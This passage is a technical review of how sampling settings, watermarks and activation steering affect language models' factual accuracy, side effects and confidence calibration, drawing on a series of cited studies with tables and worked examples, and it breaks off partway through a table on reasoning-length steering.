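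These models predate most chatbots, and a newer comparison shows a much smaller effect. In Meta's TextSeal tests, raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the unwatermarked Qwen 3.5-27B's score by only 0.3 points on SimpleQA and by an average of 1.3 points across all 12 benchmarks. The comparison covers only one model and a narrow range of temperatures, but it gives no sign that ordinary sampling makes a current model miss many of the facts it knows.

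### Cut-offs that look at confidence

Min-p sampling keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction m of the most likely token's. If m is 0.2 and Canberra has a probability of 66.5%, the cut-off is 13.3%, which excludes Melbourne at 9.0%. At a temperature of 2, Canberra has 50.6%, so the cut-off falls to 10.1% and Melbourne stays in at 18.6%. Min-p thus allows more variety when the model is less confident, which suits creative writing, where several words may fit. But on a factual question, it lets in more wrong answers when the model is most likely to be guessing.

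Li, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Smart, Not Hard*, argue for the opposite approach on reasoning tasks. One of their rules switches to greedy decoding whenever the top token's probability is below 0.3. Others use sample text to estimate how often tokens of a given rank or probability are correct, and drop those that rarely are. They compared these rules with the usual cut-offs at a temperature of 1. The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems when the most common of eight sampled answers counts as the model's answer:

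| Cut-off | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 68.4% | 79.3% |
| Top-k | 32.6% | 68.5% | 79.0% |
| Top-p | 35.5% | 71.1% | 79.5% |
| Min-p | 38.7% | 73.3% | 80.0% |

The best of the new rules reached 40.8% on the smallest model, about 2 points above min-p. By 3 billion parameters, the choice of cut-off hardly mattered. It mattered again for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B, whose long reasoning gives a badly sampled token more chances to cause an error. Switching to greedy decoding at steps where the model was unsure raised its share of correct answers from 48.7% to 55.2% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 56.1% to 59.9% on the 2025 AIME.

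Li, Su and colleagues take this as evidence that low confidence in reasoning usually reflects missing knowledge rather than several acceptable wordings. Part of their support is weak because they count a token as correct only if it matches the reference text, so a good synonym counts as an error. Another experiment is more convincing. When the model sampled freely only at its least confident steps and chose the most likely token elsewhere, taking the most common of many answers did not improve accuracy.

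The benefits of min-p are disputed. Li, Su and colleagues cite *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025), which questions its effectiveness. In Li, Su and colleagues' own results, min-p clearly outperformed top-p only on the two smaller models, and on the smallest, dropping every token with a probability below 5% did about as well as min-p.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns reasoning. The test closest to factual recall was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, where the smallest model's score rose from 17.3% without a cut-off to at most 18.7% with 32 sampled answers per question. A stricter cut-off can't supply a fact the model lacks. It makes the model repeat its best guess, which hides the disagreement between samples that might have shown it was guessing.

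A cut-off can also make an error certain when a penalty has only made it likely. In the bridge example, a repetition penalty of 1.3 left the right year with a 17% chance and the wrong one with 83%. If the decoder then applies top-p sampling at 0.8, it keeps only the wrong year, because 83% already meets the cut-off, and the user never gets the right year however many times they ask.

### What current interfaces accept

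Developers have little control over these settings in the strongest commercial models. Anthropic tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k when they call Claude Fable 5.2. On Amazon's cloud service, the earlier Fable 5 accepts only a temperature of 1 and a top-p of at least 0.99, and does not accept top-k, according to AWS's *Claude Fable 5* page.

OpenAI says that parameter support varies by model, particularly among newer reasoning models. In *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a thread on its developer forum, a user who tried a temperature of 0.1 on GPT-5 nano got an error message that the model supports only the default of 1. Another user reports in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models* that more of the company's reasoning models accept temperature, top-p and the presence and frequency penalties once the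 developer turns reasoning off. The repetition penalty that Hollows tested is found mainly in software for running open-weight models, including Transformers, vLLM, Ollama and at least a dozen other programs.

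## Does steering change only the behaviour it targets?

Activation steering, unlike a penalty or a cut-off, acts before the model scores any tokens, so one change can affect many behaviours at once. In a survey of 67 behaviours, steering one measurably changed a third to a half of the others. Developers can reduce these side effects by steering only on inputs that need it and by limiting how strongly they steer, but a setting that passes one set of tests often fails another. Steering requires access to a model's internals, and nearly all the tests below used open-weight models with 13 billion parameters or fewer.

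### How a steering direction is made

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, used the standard recipe:

1. Write about 50 pairs of prompts, one expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. For thoroughness, one prompt might ask for full coverage and the other for a short answer.
2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the prompt's last token.
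3. Subtract the second set of activations from the first and average the differences over all pairs.
4. Rescale the result to a length of 1. This is the steering direction, v.

While the model generates text, the developer changes the activations at that layer to

new activation = activation + α × n × v

where n is the typical length of the activations there and α sets the strength. A negative α pushes the model away from the behaviour.

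Suppose a layer had two numbers instead of thousands, and the average difference for thoroughness was (3, −4). Dividing by its length, 5, gives v = (0.6, −0.8). With n = 10 and α = 0.05, steering adds (0.3, −0.4) at every token. Any later calculation that uses either number will change, including those unrelated to thoroughness.

The best layer and strength differ between models. Raj (2026) found in *How Far Can You Steer?* that steering worked best about 35% to 52% of the way through two Llama models and Mistral 7B, but 63% to 70% of the way through Qwen2.5 7B. In Ong and colleagues' tests, the largest usable steering strength was 0.8% to 6% of the typical activation length on Gemma 3 4B, depending on the behaviour, and 30% to 80% on Qwen2.5 7B.

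### Side effects across 67 behaviours

Ong and colleagues steered three models towards and away from behaviours that ranged from empathy to adding security checks to code. They used 96 prompts, five strengths and four outputs at each strength, for a total of about 128,000 outputs per model. An independent model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every output on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores and multiplied its slope by the range of usable strengths to get the effect, which is the total change in score from the strongest negative steering to the strongest positive steering.

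| Model | Behaviours that steering could control | Pairs with a side effect | Median side effect | Largest tenth, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 52 | 33% | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 49% | 0.25 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.76 |

In a small control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. The median side effect of 0.20 to 0.25 points is modest on a four-point scale, but some side effects were much larger. For example, steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (how often it makes unrequested suggestions) by 1.09 points.

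About 64% of the variation in these effects lay along a single axis, from elaborate answers with more examples, background and unrequested suggestions to short, punchy ones. Response length explained at most 19% of the effects, so the content of the answers changed as well. After Ong and colleagues removed this axis, about half of the significant side effects remained mostly intact.

### Thoroughness and hedging

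None of the 67 behaviours is factual accuracy. Several concern how a model handles doubt and evidence:

| Behaviour | What the judge looks for |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty disclosure | The answer states its confidence, gaps in knowledge or reasons for doubt |
| Evidence-boundedness | It hedges or declines when the evidence is thin |
| Quantitative caution | It gives ranges or flags uncertainty instead of falsely precise figures |
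| Context faithfulness | It uses only information from the supplied text |
| Misconception correction | It identifies and corrects a false belief in the question |
| Verification | It checks its own answer by a second method |

Steering Gemma 3 4B towards thoroughness also made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards uncertainty disclosure made it less thorough. This may be because fuller answers have more room for caveats, while answers that focus on uncertainty may cover less of the question.

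It is unknown whether the extra hedging helps readers, because the judge scored whether an answer expressed doubt without checking whether the doubt was justified. It would give two equally confident answers the same score for uncertainty disclosure, even if one had the right date and the other had the wrong date.

The scores are also uncertain. A second AI judge largely agreed with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93 on the outputs it re-scored. But when one of the researchers rated examples of 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, the researcher's ratings matched those scores well enough to pass a preset threshold on only four behaviours, none of which concerned accuracy or doubt.

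Steering towards better use of evidence also caused problems. On Gemma 3 4B, context faithfulness ranked 15th of 52 for total side effects, but Ong and colleagues used 2.5 times the strength that a later check found safe, which may have inflated the result. On Gemma 3 12B, they found no usable strength for steering towards verification.

### Why similar directions are a poor warning

Developers sometimes try to predict side effects by checking whether two steering directions point the same way. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

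cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Swapping the two directions doesn't change it, so it cannot show that steering towards thoroughness increases disclosure while steering towards disclosure reduces thoroughness.

A made-up example shows how both can happen. Let the thoroughness direction be (1, 0) and the disclosure direction (0.6, 0.8), which gives a cosine similarity of 0.6. Suppose the later layers produce thoroughness in proportion to the first number minus the second, and disclosure in proportion to half their sum. Steering then has these effects:

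| Steered towards | Change in thoroughness | Change in disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| Disclosure | −0.2 | +0.7 |

Steering works as intended in both cases, but the side effects have opposite signs. Cosine similarity compares only the two steering vectors and does not measure how the later layers use them.

Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18% to 26% had side effects with opposite signs, so any symmetric measure must get the sign of at least one side effect wrong in each of those pairs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best adjusted version explained 23%. Raj's results also suggest that cosine similarity carries some information about the sign of a side effect but very little about its size. Across 1,176 measurements, its rank correlation with the side effects was 0.29, which fell to 0.04 when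 Raj ignored the signs.

Ong and colleagues' own forecast estimates how a push will change as it passes through the later layers, then compares the result with a probe trained to recognise the other behaviour. It needs only 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary outputs per model and no steered ones. They flagged the tenth of the pairs with the largest predicted effects and checked whether each forecast had the right sign:

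| Model | Forecast | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 68% | 66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 78% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71% | 67% |

Always guessing the more common sign would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. The forecast's lead over cosine similarity was not statistically significant on any model. A clearer advantage of the forecast is that it also covers behaviours for which nobody has a working steering direction.

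Neither method removes the need to test a steered model. The forecast flagged only 18% to 23% of the largest side effects. The size of an effect depended mostly on how easily the affected behaviour changes, and a simple average over earlier steering experiments identified the largest effects better than the forecast did.

### Steering only when it is needed

The formula steers every answer in the same way, including answers that were fine without steering. Conditional steering first checks whether the input calls for the behaviour. Riedler, Antonelli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AMBISTEER* on three 8-billion-parameter models that answer questions about images. If an image shows several men, "What is the man holding?" has no single answer, and the model should ask which man the user means or describe each one.

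Steering alone did little. On ambiguous questions of this kind, Qwen3-VL asked for clarification 3% of the time with steering, 44% with a prompt that told it to, and 92% with both. But the combination also made models ask for clarification or list several answers when the question was clear. AmbiSteer therefore uses a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, then steers towards these responses if it is and away from them if it isn't. The averages for three models and two datasets were:

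| Method | Clarified or listed, ambiguous questions | Clarified or listed, clear questions | Handled appropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt and steering | 86.4% | 66.3% | 59.0% |
| AmbiSteer | 73.6% | 17.0% | 77.0% |

This is good evidence that a developer can confine steering to the inputs that need it, as long as the classifier is accurate. On the dataset where the classifier was right only 77% of the time, its mistakes accounted for most of the remaining errors.

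Steered models sometimes chose the right kind of response but got facts wrong. A human rater checked 50 steered answers to ambiguous questions from each model. Between 9 and 16 of each model's answers rightly listed several possibilities but contained a factual error. Riedler and colleagues give no matching figure for unsteered answers, so the steering may not have caused these errors.

### How much strength is too much?

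Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, generated 1.4 million steered outputs from three models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters. They counted an output as a success if it answered the prompt coherently and showed the intended feature, such as emojis or a formal tone. As steering strength increased, the success rate rose and then fell, because weak steering had no visible effect and strong steering ruined the answer. Only 11% to 23% of outputs succeeded, depending on the model and method, though these averages include many strengths that were clearly too low or too high.

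The range of usable steering strengths can be narrow. *Model vs. User* (2026) steered models towards particular human values. The coherence score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fell from 90.3 at a strength of 3 to 11.6 at 5. At a strength of 4, the score was 91.0 when the model was steered towards one value and 28.5 when it was steered towards the opposing one.

Several methods help developers find a usable steering strength. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) recommends searching only below the point where a few tokens receive nearly all the probability or the output stops depending on the prompt. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) repeatedly halves the search range until the text reaches a chosen level of coherence. Fan and colleagues predict from the first few tokens whether a strength will work. Their method found about 98% as many successes as an exhaustive search while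 generating 11% as much text. All three methods guard against garbled output but not factual errors.

For each of four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, Raj instead chose the steering strength that changed the target behaviour most while keeping the estimated accuracy loss on three multiple-choice tests within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The 1-point limit ruled out steering in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed when Raj tested them on new questions. With the 3-point limit, 40 of 55 settings passed.

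Those limits did not prevent losses in abilities that the three tests don't measure. At the settings chosen under the 3-point limit, accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 points. Raj used only 64 of its questions, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 56 cases, so the average is more informative than any single result.

### Settings that fail when the input changes

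A fixed setting can also work on ordinary inputs and fail on unusual ones. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé III (2026) steered models with up to 8 billion parameters to follow a supplied passage when it contradicted what the models had learned in training. On ordinary inputs, the steered models followed the passage more often, largely kept their scores on general tests and could still answer from memory when there was no passage. But they also became more likely to base their answers on irrelevant or misleading passages.

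Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, turned this concern into a benchmark with three gates. A method must control the target behaviour, preserve general abilities and keep working when the input changes, all at one fixed strength. The table shows the outcomes for steering refusals with ITI, the method originally designed to make answers more truthful, and contrastive activation addition (CAA), which averages differences as described above:

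| Model | CAA: control | CAA: abilities | CAA: changed inputs | ITI: control | ITI: abilities | ITI: changed inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Gemma 7B | Fail | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail |

No setting passed all three gates, but the benchmark is strict. Ding and colleagues chose each steering strength for maximum control, without limiting the loss of ability. The last gate also depends on the worst result under any change to the input. The most damaging change was rewriting the prompt in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits. On a hallucination test, it reduced the probability that Llama 2 7B gave the targeted answer under CAA from 78% to 49%. A model of that size may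 not be able to read Base64, so this drop is weak evidence about steering. Milder changes, such as giving the model a role to play, had mixed effects, and some strengthened the steering.

### Telling a specific effect from general disruption

If a direction really controls errors, pushing one way should increase them and pushing the other way should reduce them. If any strong push simply disrupts the model, errors should rise both ways. A simple calculation separates the two:

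specific effect = (score at +α − score at −α) / 2

general effect = (score at +α + score at −α) / 2 − score at 0

Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, provides data for this calculation. Zolfaghari trained one copy of each model on correct answers and another on plausible but wrong ones, and used the difference between their average activations as an "incorrectness" direction. The table shows error rates when Zolfaghari subtracted or added this direction in the copy trained on correct answers, with the two effects in percentage points:

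| Model and strength | Subtracted | No steering | Added | Specific effect | General effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1 | 78.3% | 53.3% | 80.0% | +0.8 | +25.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 2 | 55.0% | 53.3% | 80.0% | +12.5 | +14.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 2 | 58.3% | 43.3% | 61.7% | +1.7 | +16.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 2 | 56.7% | 45.0% | 60.0% | +1.7 | +13.3 |
| Pythia 1.4B, 2 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 55.0% | +2.5 | +2.5 |

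In most rows the general effect is much larger, so subtracting "incorrectness" did not make the models more accurate. But each rate comes from only 60 questions and has a standard error of about 6.5 points. The steering was also very strong, since a strength of 1 adds a vector as long as the typical activation. Many of the steered answers that Zolfaghari inspected repeated the same few tokens, and the automatic scoring is unreliable on such text. Zolfaghari draws no conclusion about whether the direction causes errors.

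Raj found the same pattern at strengths chosen to limit the damage. An AI judge scored written answers for hallucination from 0 to 4. The average was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 whether Raj steered towards hallucination or away from it, so the general effect was 0.22 and there was no specific effect. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, did depend on the direction of steering. Its score was 1.35 when Raj steered away from it, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj steered towards it, a specific effect of 0.71.

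Yet the hallucination direction had looked specific in a multiple-choice test. On TruthfulQA questions with two options, it shifted the models' choices as intended in seven of eight cases. A developer who relied on that test could conclude that steering away from hallucination was safe, then find more invented content in the models' written answers.

A steering direction can also look more specific than it is when it is compared only with random directions of equal length. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026), a direction meant to make a Qwen model perform a particular task had an effect of 0.54, against 0.18 for a random direction, but three non-random directions from other sources had effects of 0.61 to 0.67. On a Llama model, by contrast, the intended direction had an effect of 0.82 and none of the comparison directions exceeded 0.09. The low figure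 for random directions in Ong and colleagues' survey therefore shows that the side effects are real, but not that each one is specific to a particular behaviour.

The survey by Ong and colleagues could also miss general disruption. If steering in either direction lowers a score by the same amount, the fitted line is flat and the survey shows no side effect. They checked for curved responses and found only slight ones, but they checked only the pairs that already had a significant slope. Steering could easily reduce factual accuracy equally in both directions, because a push either way moves the activations away from those the model normally produces.

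## Does confidence still match accuracy after an intervention?

The answer depends on the measure of confidence. Token probabilities, agreement between samples and stated confidence respond differently to the same intervention, so one can stay well calibrated while another does not. In the tests below, decoding methods meant to improve factual accuracy raised token probabilities without making them a better guide to errors. Steering lowered stated confidence towards the models' accuracy but did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones. Direct measurements under watermarks, constraints and penalties are scarce. All the models tested had 32 billion parameters or fewer.

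### Token probabilities before and after the change

Suppose a well-calibrated model answers many questions that have two possible answers each. It always gives the leading answer a probability of 0.80, and that answer is right 80% of the time. The decoder samples with a green-list watermark that has a bias of 2 and half the vocabulary green. An experimenter could take the confidence in each answer from the model's original probabilities or from the watermarked ones:

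| Colours | Answer given | Share of all answers | Original confidence | Watermarked confidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both the same | Leading | 40.0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Both the same | Rival | 10.0% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Leading green, rival red | Leading | 24.2% | 80% | 97% | 80% |
| Leading green, rival red | Rival | 0.8% | 20% | 3% | 20% |
| Leading red, rival green | Leading | 8.8% | 80% | 35% | 80% |
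| Leading red, rival green | Rival | 16.2% | 20% | 65% | 20% |

The original probabilities stay perfectly calibrated, although the watermark lowers accuracy from 68% to 64%. The decoder gives the rival answer more often, but the original confidence in that answer is only 20%, which matches its accuracy. *Watermarkability* (2026) describes the same tendency more generally, with a bias towards initially improbable tokens making the decoder select less likely text. The watermarked probabilities have an expected calibration error of about 0.15. The largest gap is in the last row, where the confidence is 65% but only 20% of the answers are right.

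The original probabilities work well as confidence scores here because the colours are unrelated to which answer is true. They may not work as well in a long answer, where earlier watermarked words also change the model's own probabilities, as Ye and colleagues point out. Under Gumbel-max, the watermarked probabilities are useless as confidence scores because the choice of token is certain once the key is fixed, so every answer would get a confidence of 100%.

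The opposite mismatch arises when the answer follows the original probabilities but the confidence comes from altered ones. Suppose the same model uses greedy decoding and the developer lowers the temperature from 1 to 0.5. Every answer stays the same, so 80% are still right, but the probability of the leading answer rises from 80% to 94%. The model now looks overconfident by 14 percentage points.

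Masking can make a model's probabilities match its accuracy better. In the earlier capital-city example, blocking "I don't know" raised the right city's probability from 30% to 60%, and 60% of the answers were then right. But a mask that works token by token can also make the probabilities misleading. In the Boston and New Orleans example, it gave New Orleans a probability of 65%, compared with 22% under grammar-aligned decoding, the goal of *AdapTrack*. If the list of answers is short, a developer can get the exact aligned probabilities by scoring each whole answer without the mask and then rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1.

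### Agreement that comes from the settings

Agreement between repeated samples depends on how much randomness the decoder allows. Suppose a calibrated model gives one answer a probability of 0.60 and its only rival 0.40 on every question. With enough samples per question, the results are:

| Decoding | Samples that give the most common answer | Most common answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 60% |
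| Temperature 0.5 | 69% | 60% |
| Temperature 0.25 | 84% | 60% |
| Top-p at 0.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gumbel-max with one fixed key | 100% | 52% |

Lowering the temperature or excluding unlikely tokens makes the samples agree more, but the most common answer is no more likely to be right. A fixed watermark key is worse because it repeats a single random draw. That draw is the rival answer 40% of the time, and every sample then repeats it.

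SynthID keeps some randomness, so its samples can still differ. But if one round of its two-candidate tournament favours the rival answer, that answer will appear in 64% of the samples, even though it is right only 40% of the time. Someone using a commercial chatbot can't change the watermarking key to avoid this.

### The words that state confidence

When a model states its confidence in words or numbers, an intervention can change the stated confidence as well as the answer. Suppose a model answers a long list of questions and follows each answer with "90%". As with the repeated name in the earlier example, a frequency penalty of 0.3 could lower the probability of "90" from 95% to 50% after ten uses. The model would then tend to state lower confidence in later answers just because of their position in the list.

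A constraint can also change the confidence a model states. If a form accepts only "high" or "low", a model that would have written "medium" has to write one of those instead. A watermark can change a stated confidence from "80" to "90", and steering applied throughout a reply can change both the answer and its stated confidence.

An experimenter can separate these effects by asking for the answer and the confidence in two steps and intervening in only one. This shows whether a change comes from the answer or the confidence, but a user normally receives both under the same intervention.

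### Token confidence under other decoding methods

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2025), in *Decoding Uncertainty*, compared nine decoding methods, none of which uses random sampling, on question answering, summarising, translation and programming. They computed confidence from the probability of the whole output and, separately, from the average entropy of its tokens.

The prediction-rejection ratio measures how well confidence ranks answers by quality. To compute it, the experimenter discards answers one by one, starting with the least confident, and tracks the average quality of those that remain. A score of 100 means that the worst answers always went first. A negative score means that confidence tends to be higher on worse answers. The ratio does not measure calibration, because halving every confidence value would change calibration but leave the ratio the same.

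The table gives the ratios on TriviaQA, with confidence taken from the probability of the whole answer. Beam search keeps several of the most probable partial answers at each step instead of one. Contrastive search chooses among likely tokens and avoids those too similar to the preceding text.

| Model | Greedy | Beam search | Contrastive search | Contrastive decoding | DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
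| Llama 2 7B Chat | 63.0 | 63.6 | 63.7 | 16.0 | 61.2 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 57.1 | 56.3 | 57.9 | 6.4 | 55.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.8 | 22.9 | 16.9 | 17.8 | 20.1 |
| Zephyr 7B | 64.9 | 53.3 | 65.2 | – | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 67.6 | 62.9 | 67.6 | −21.9 | 64.6 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.4 | 65.6 | 71.6 | −9.9 | 65.0 |

DoLa scored below greedy decoding on all six models, usually by a small margin. It also made the models appear much more confident. Average token entropy fell from 0.13 to 0.05 on Llama 2 7B and from 0.80 to 0.41 on Llama 3 8B, while answer quality barely changed (from 11.4 to 11.6 and from 5.8 to 5.9, out of 100). On these two models, the higher confidence was also slightly less useful for finding bad answers.

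Contrastive decoding did far more damage. On the Qwen models, higher output probabilities tended to go with worse answers. The damage depended on the confidence measure, since token entropy from the same method on Qwen2.5 7B still gave a ratio of 48.4, against 60.9 for greedy decoding. In translation, contrastive decoding improved the ranking on Llama 2 7B from 38.7 to 49.3 when Hashimoto and colleagues scored quality by overlap with a human translation.

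Some of the apparent link between confidence and quality in the TriviaQA ratios may come from reply length. The quality score measures word overlap with a short reference answer, so a long, chatty reply scores badly even if it is correct. Long replies also have lower total probability.

Hashimoto and colleagues also ran a small test of temperature and top-p sampling on Llama 2 7B. The TriviaQA ratio was 63.7 with temperature sampling and 61.8 with top-p sampling, compared with 63.0 for greedy decoding, so ordinary sampling hardly affected how well token probabilities ranked the answers.

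### Beam search as a source of alternatives

Beam search seems to work better when it supplies answers for comparison than when it chooses the answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) kept each model's greedy answer and used beam search to find ten different alternatives. Ordinary sampling is wasteful for this purpose because 30% to 50% of the samples for very short answers repeated an earlier one.

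Their simplest measure of uncertainty is

uncertainty = Σ wᵢ × (1 − sᵢ), where wᵢ = pᵢ / Σ pⱼ

Here pᵢ is the probability of alternative i, and sᵢ is its similarity in meaning to the greedy answer, from 0 to 1. The weights make likely alternatives count more than unlikely ones.

Suppose a beam of three contains "Canberra" at 0.55, "Sydney" at 0.25 and "Melbourne" at 0.05, and the greedy answer is "Canberra". The three probabilities add up to 0.85, so the uncertainty is 0.30 / 0.85, or 0.35. If everything outside the beam also disagrees with "Canberra", the true figure is 0.45, and the beam has missed by 0.10. Three random samples would typically miss by about 0.29. Fadeeva and colleagues prove that a beam of M answers has a smaller expected squared error than M samples whenever the beam holds more than

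1 − 1 / (2√M)

of the total probability. For ten answers the threshold is 84%. Only 22.7% of TriviaQA questions met it on Gemma 3 4B, but the condition is stricter than necessary, and beam search can also win below it.

They tested the method on six sets of questions with short answers. Their version of the prediction-rejection ratio runs up to 1, and a random ordering scores 0:

| Model | Ordinary sampling | Beam search |
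|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.505 | 0.543 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0.379 | 0.417 |
| Gemma 3 4B, base | 0.630 | 0.650 |
| Gemma 3 4B, instruct | 0.206 | 0.252 |
| Qwen 3 8B, base | 0.477 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 3 8B, instruct | 0.327 | 0.355 |

The gains for both Llama models and the instruct version of Gemma are larger than the margins of error on their scores. The gains for the other three models are smaller than those margins, but all six are in the same direction. The greedy answers were the same in both columns, so confidence became somewhat more informative here without any change in accuracy. The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, and the method needs access to token probabilities.

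A separate test varied the temperature of ordinary sampling. On TriviaQA with the base version of Gemma 3 4B, the ratio was 0.703 at a temperature of 0.7, 0.742 at 1.0 and 0.680 at 1.7. Samples carry less information when they agree too often or too rarely. The best temperature varied, though, and was 0.7, the lowest tested, for Llama 3.1 8B on questions about a supplied passage. Fadeeva and colleagues reweighted the samples to correct for temperature, so these figures may understate how much temperature affects a plain count of matching answers.

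### Steering stated confidence down

Some researchers change stated confidence on purpose. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, had two 3-billion-parameter models answer factual questions and then rate their own answers from 0 to 99. They looked for the parts of each model that push the rating up:

1. Take questions that the model got wrong with high confidence.
2. Replace the model's answer in the prompt with the correct one, which often lowers its preference for high numbers.
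3. Trace that drop to individual components and select the ten that contribute most.
4. Average the change in each component's output to get an overconfidence direction.

When the model was about to write its rating, they subtracted this direction from the ten components, multiplied by a strength α. The answer was already in place, so the steering could not change accuracy. These are some of the results for Llama 3.2 3B on PopQA, a set of 14,267 questions about facts, many of them obscure:

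| Strength | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.570 | 0.495 |
| 0.3 | 0.338 | 0.287 |
| 0.4 | 0.196 | 0.189 |
| 0.5 | 0.063 | 0.146 |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 0.161 |
| 0.8 | 0.031 | 0.163 |

At a steering strength of 0.6, calibration error was almost zero, but the Brier score was worse than at 0.5. Accuracy was the same at both strengths, so the ratings had most likely become worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A developer who tuned the steering by calibration error alone would choose 0.6, even though its ratings are less informative.

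A simple comparison helps to show how much information the steered ratings contain. A model that gave every answer the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy, would have a Brier score of accuracy × (1 − accuracy). Here is that benchmark for Qwen2.5 3B, alongside its best steered scores:

| Questions | Accuracy | Brier, no steering | Brier, best steering | Brier, same confidence every time |
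|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 17% | 0.430 | 0.130 | 0.141 |
| NQOpen | 21% | 0.485 | 0.159 | 0.165 |
| MMLU | 62.5% | 0.310 | 0.263 | 0.234 |

On PopQA and NQOpen, which takes its questions from real Google searches, the steered ratings were only slightly better than a constant rating, and on MMLU they were worse. Most of the large improvement over the unsteered model therefore came from lowering ratings that had been far too high.

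One of the paper's checks supports this. When the model had wrongly called Henry Feilden an architect, the researchers could replace "architect" with the correct "politician", the wrong but plausible "priest", or "board game". Across the dataset, all three kinds of replacement reduced the preference for high ratings by similar amounts (8.5, 7.7 and 8.7 on the paper's logit scale) and identified largely the same components. Zhao and colleagues conclude that these components respond to the answer the model has committed to, mostly regardless of whether it is true.

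Steering reduced a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's calibration error on PopQA from 0.647 to 0.068. Platt scaling, which fits a curve from stated confidence to accuracy on labelled examples, gave a lower calibration error than steering in all four comparisons. For Qwen2.5 3B on NQOpen, the error was 0.016 with Platt scaling and 0.103 with steering. Zhao and colleagues don't claim to beat such methods and present steering mainly as evidence about how overconfidence arises.

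### Changing confidence while the answer stays fixed

Stated confidence can also rise or fall without the answer's quality changing. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (2026), Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B a question and the answer it had already produced, then asked for a confidence category. Adding a high-confidence direction at the line break just after the answer raised the stated confidence, and adding a low-confidence direction lowered it. Making the same change one token later had no effect.

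They also copied the activations at that line break from one question to another. Copying from a low-confidence question to a high-confidence one lowered the stated confidence, and copying in the other direction raised it, although the question and answer in the prompt stayed the same. This suggests that the model evaluates its answer before it reaches the request for a rating, then uses that evaluation to produce the rating.

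Six measures based on the answer's token probabilities explained only 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained up to 38%. A temperature change or a watermark could therefore alter the token probabilities without changing stated confidence much, as long as the answer stayed the same.

Average token probability was a better guide to errors than stated confidence, though. Without steering, a right answer had a higher average token probability than a wrong one 75% of the time, and higher stated confidence 71% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Kumaran and colleagues wanted to find out how the model produces its ratings, not to improve them. But accuracy was fixed, so average confidence cannot have matched it after both a large shift up and a large shift down.

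### Confidence and the length of reasoning

In reasoning models, confidence also affects how long the model keeps checking. Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) studied three 32-billion-parameter models in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. In 84% to 89% of runs, the model proposed only one distinct answer but proposed it about five to nine times before stopping.

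At each proposal, the researchers added the words "My confidence in this answer, on a scale from 0 to 9, is" and read the probabilities of the digits. They used the difference between the average activations for high and low ratings as a confidence direction. Adding this direction made words such as "Wait" less likely to follow a proposal, and subtracting it made them more likely.

They also applied a weak version of the steering to whole runs, either from the start or after the first 5,000 tokens. The averages over five sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions were:

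| Model | Length, from start | Accuracy, from start | Length, after delay | Accuracy, after delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | −15.2% | −2.3 points | −7.1% | −0.7 points |
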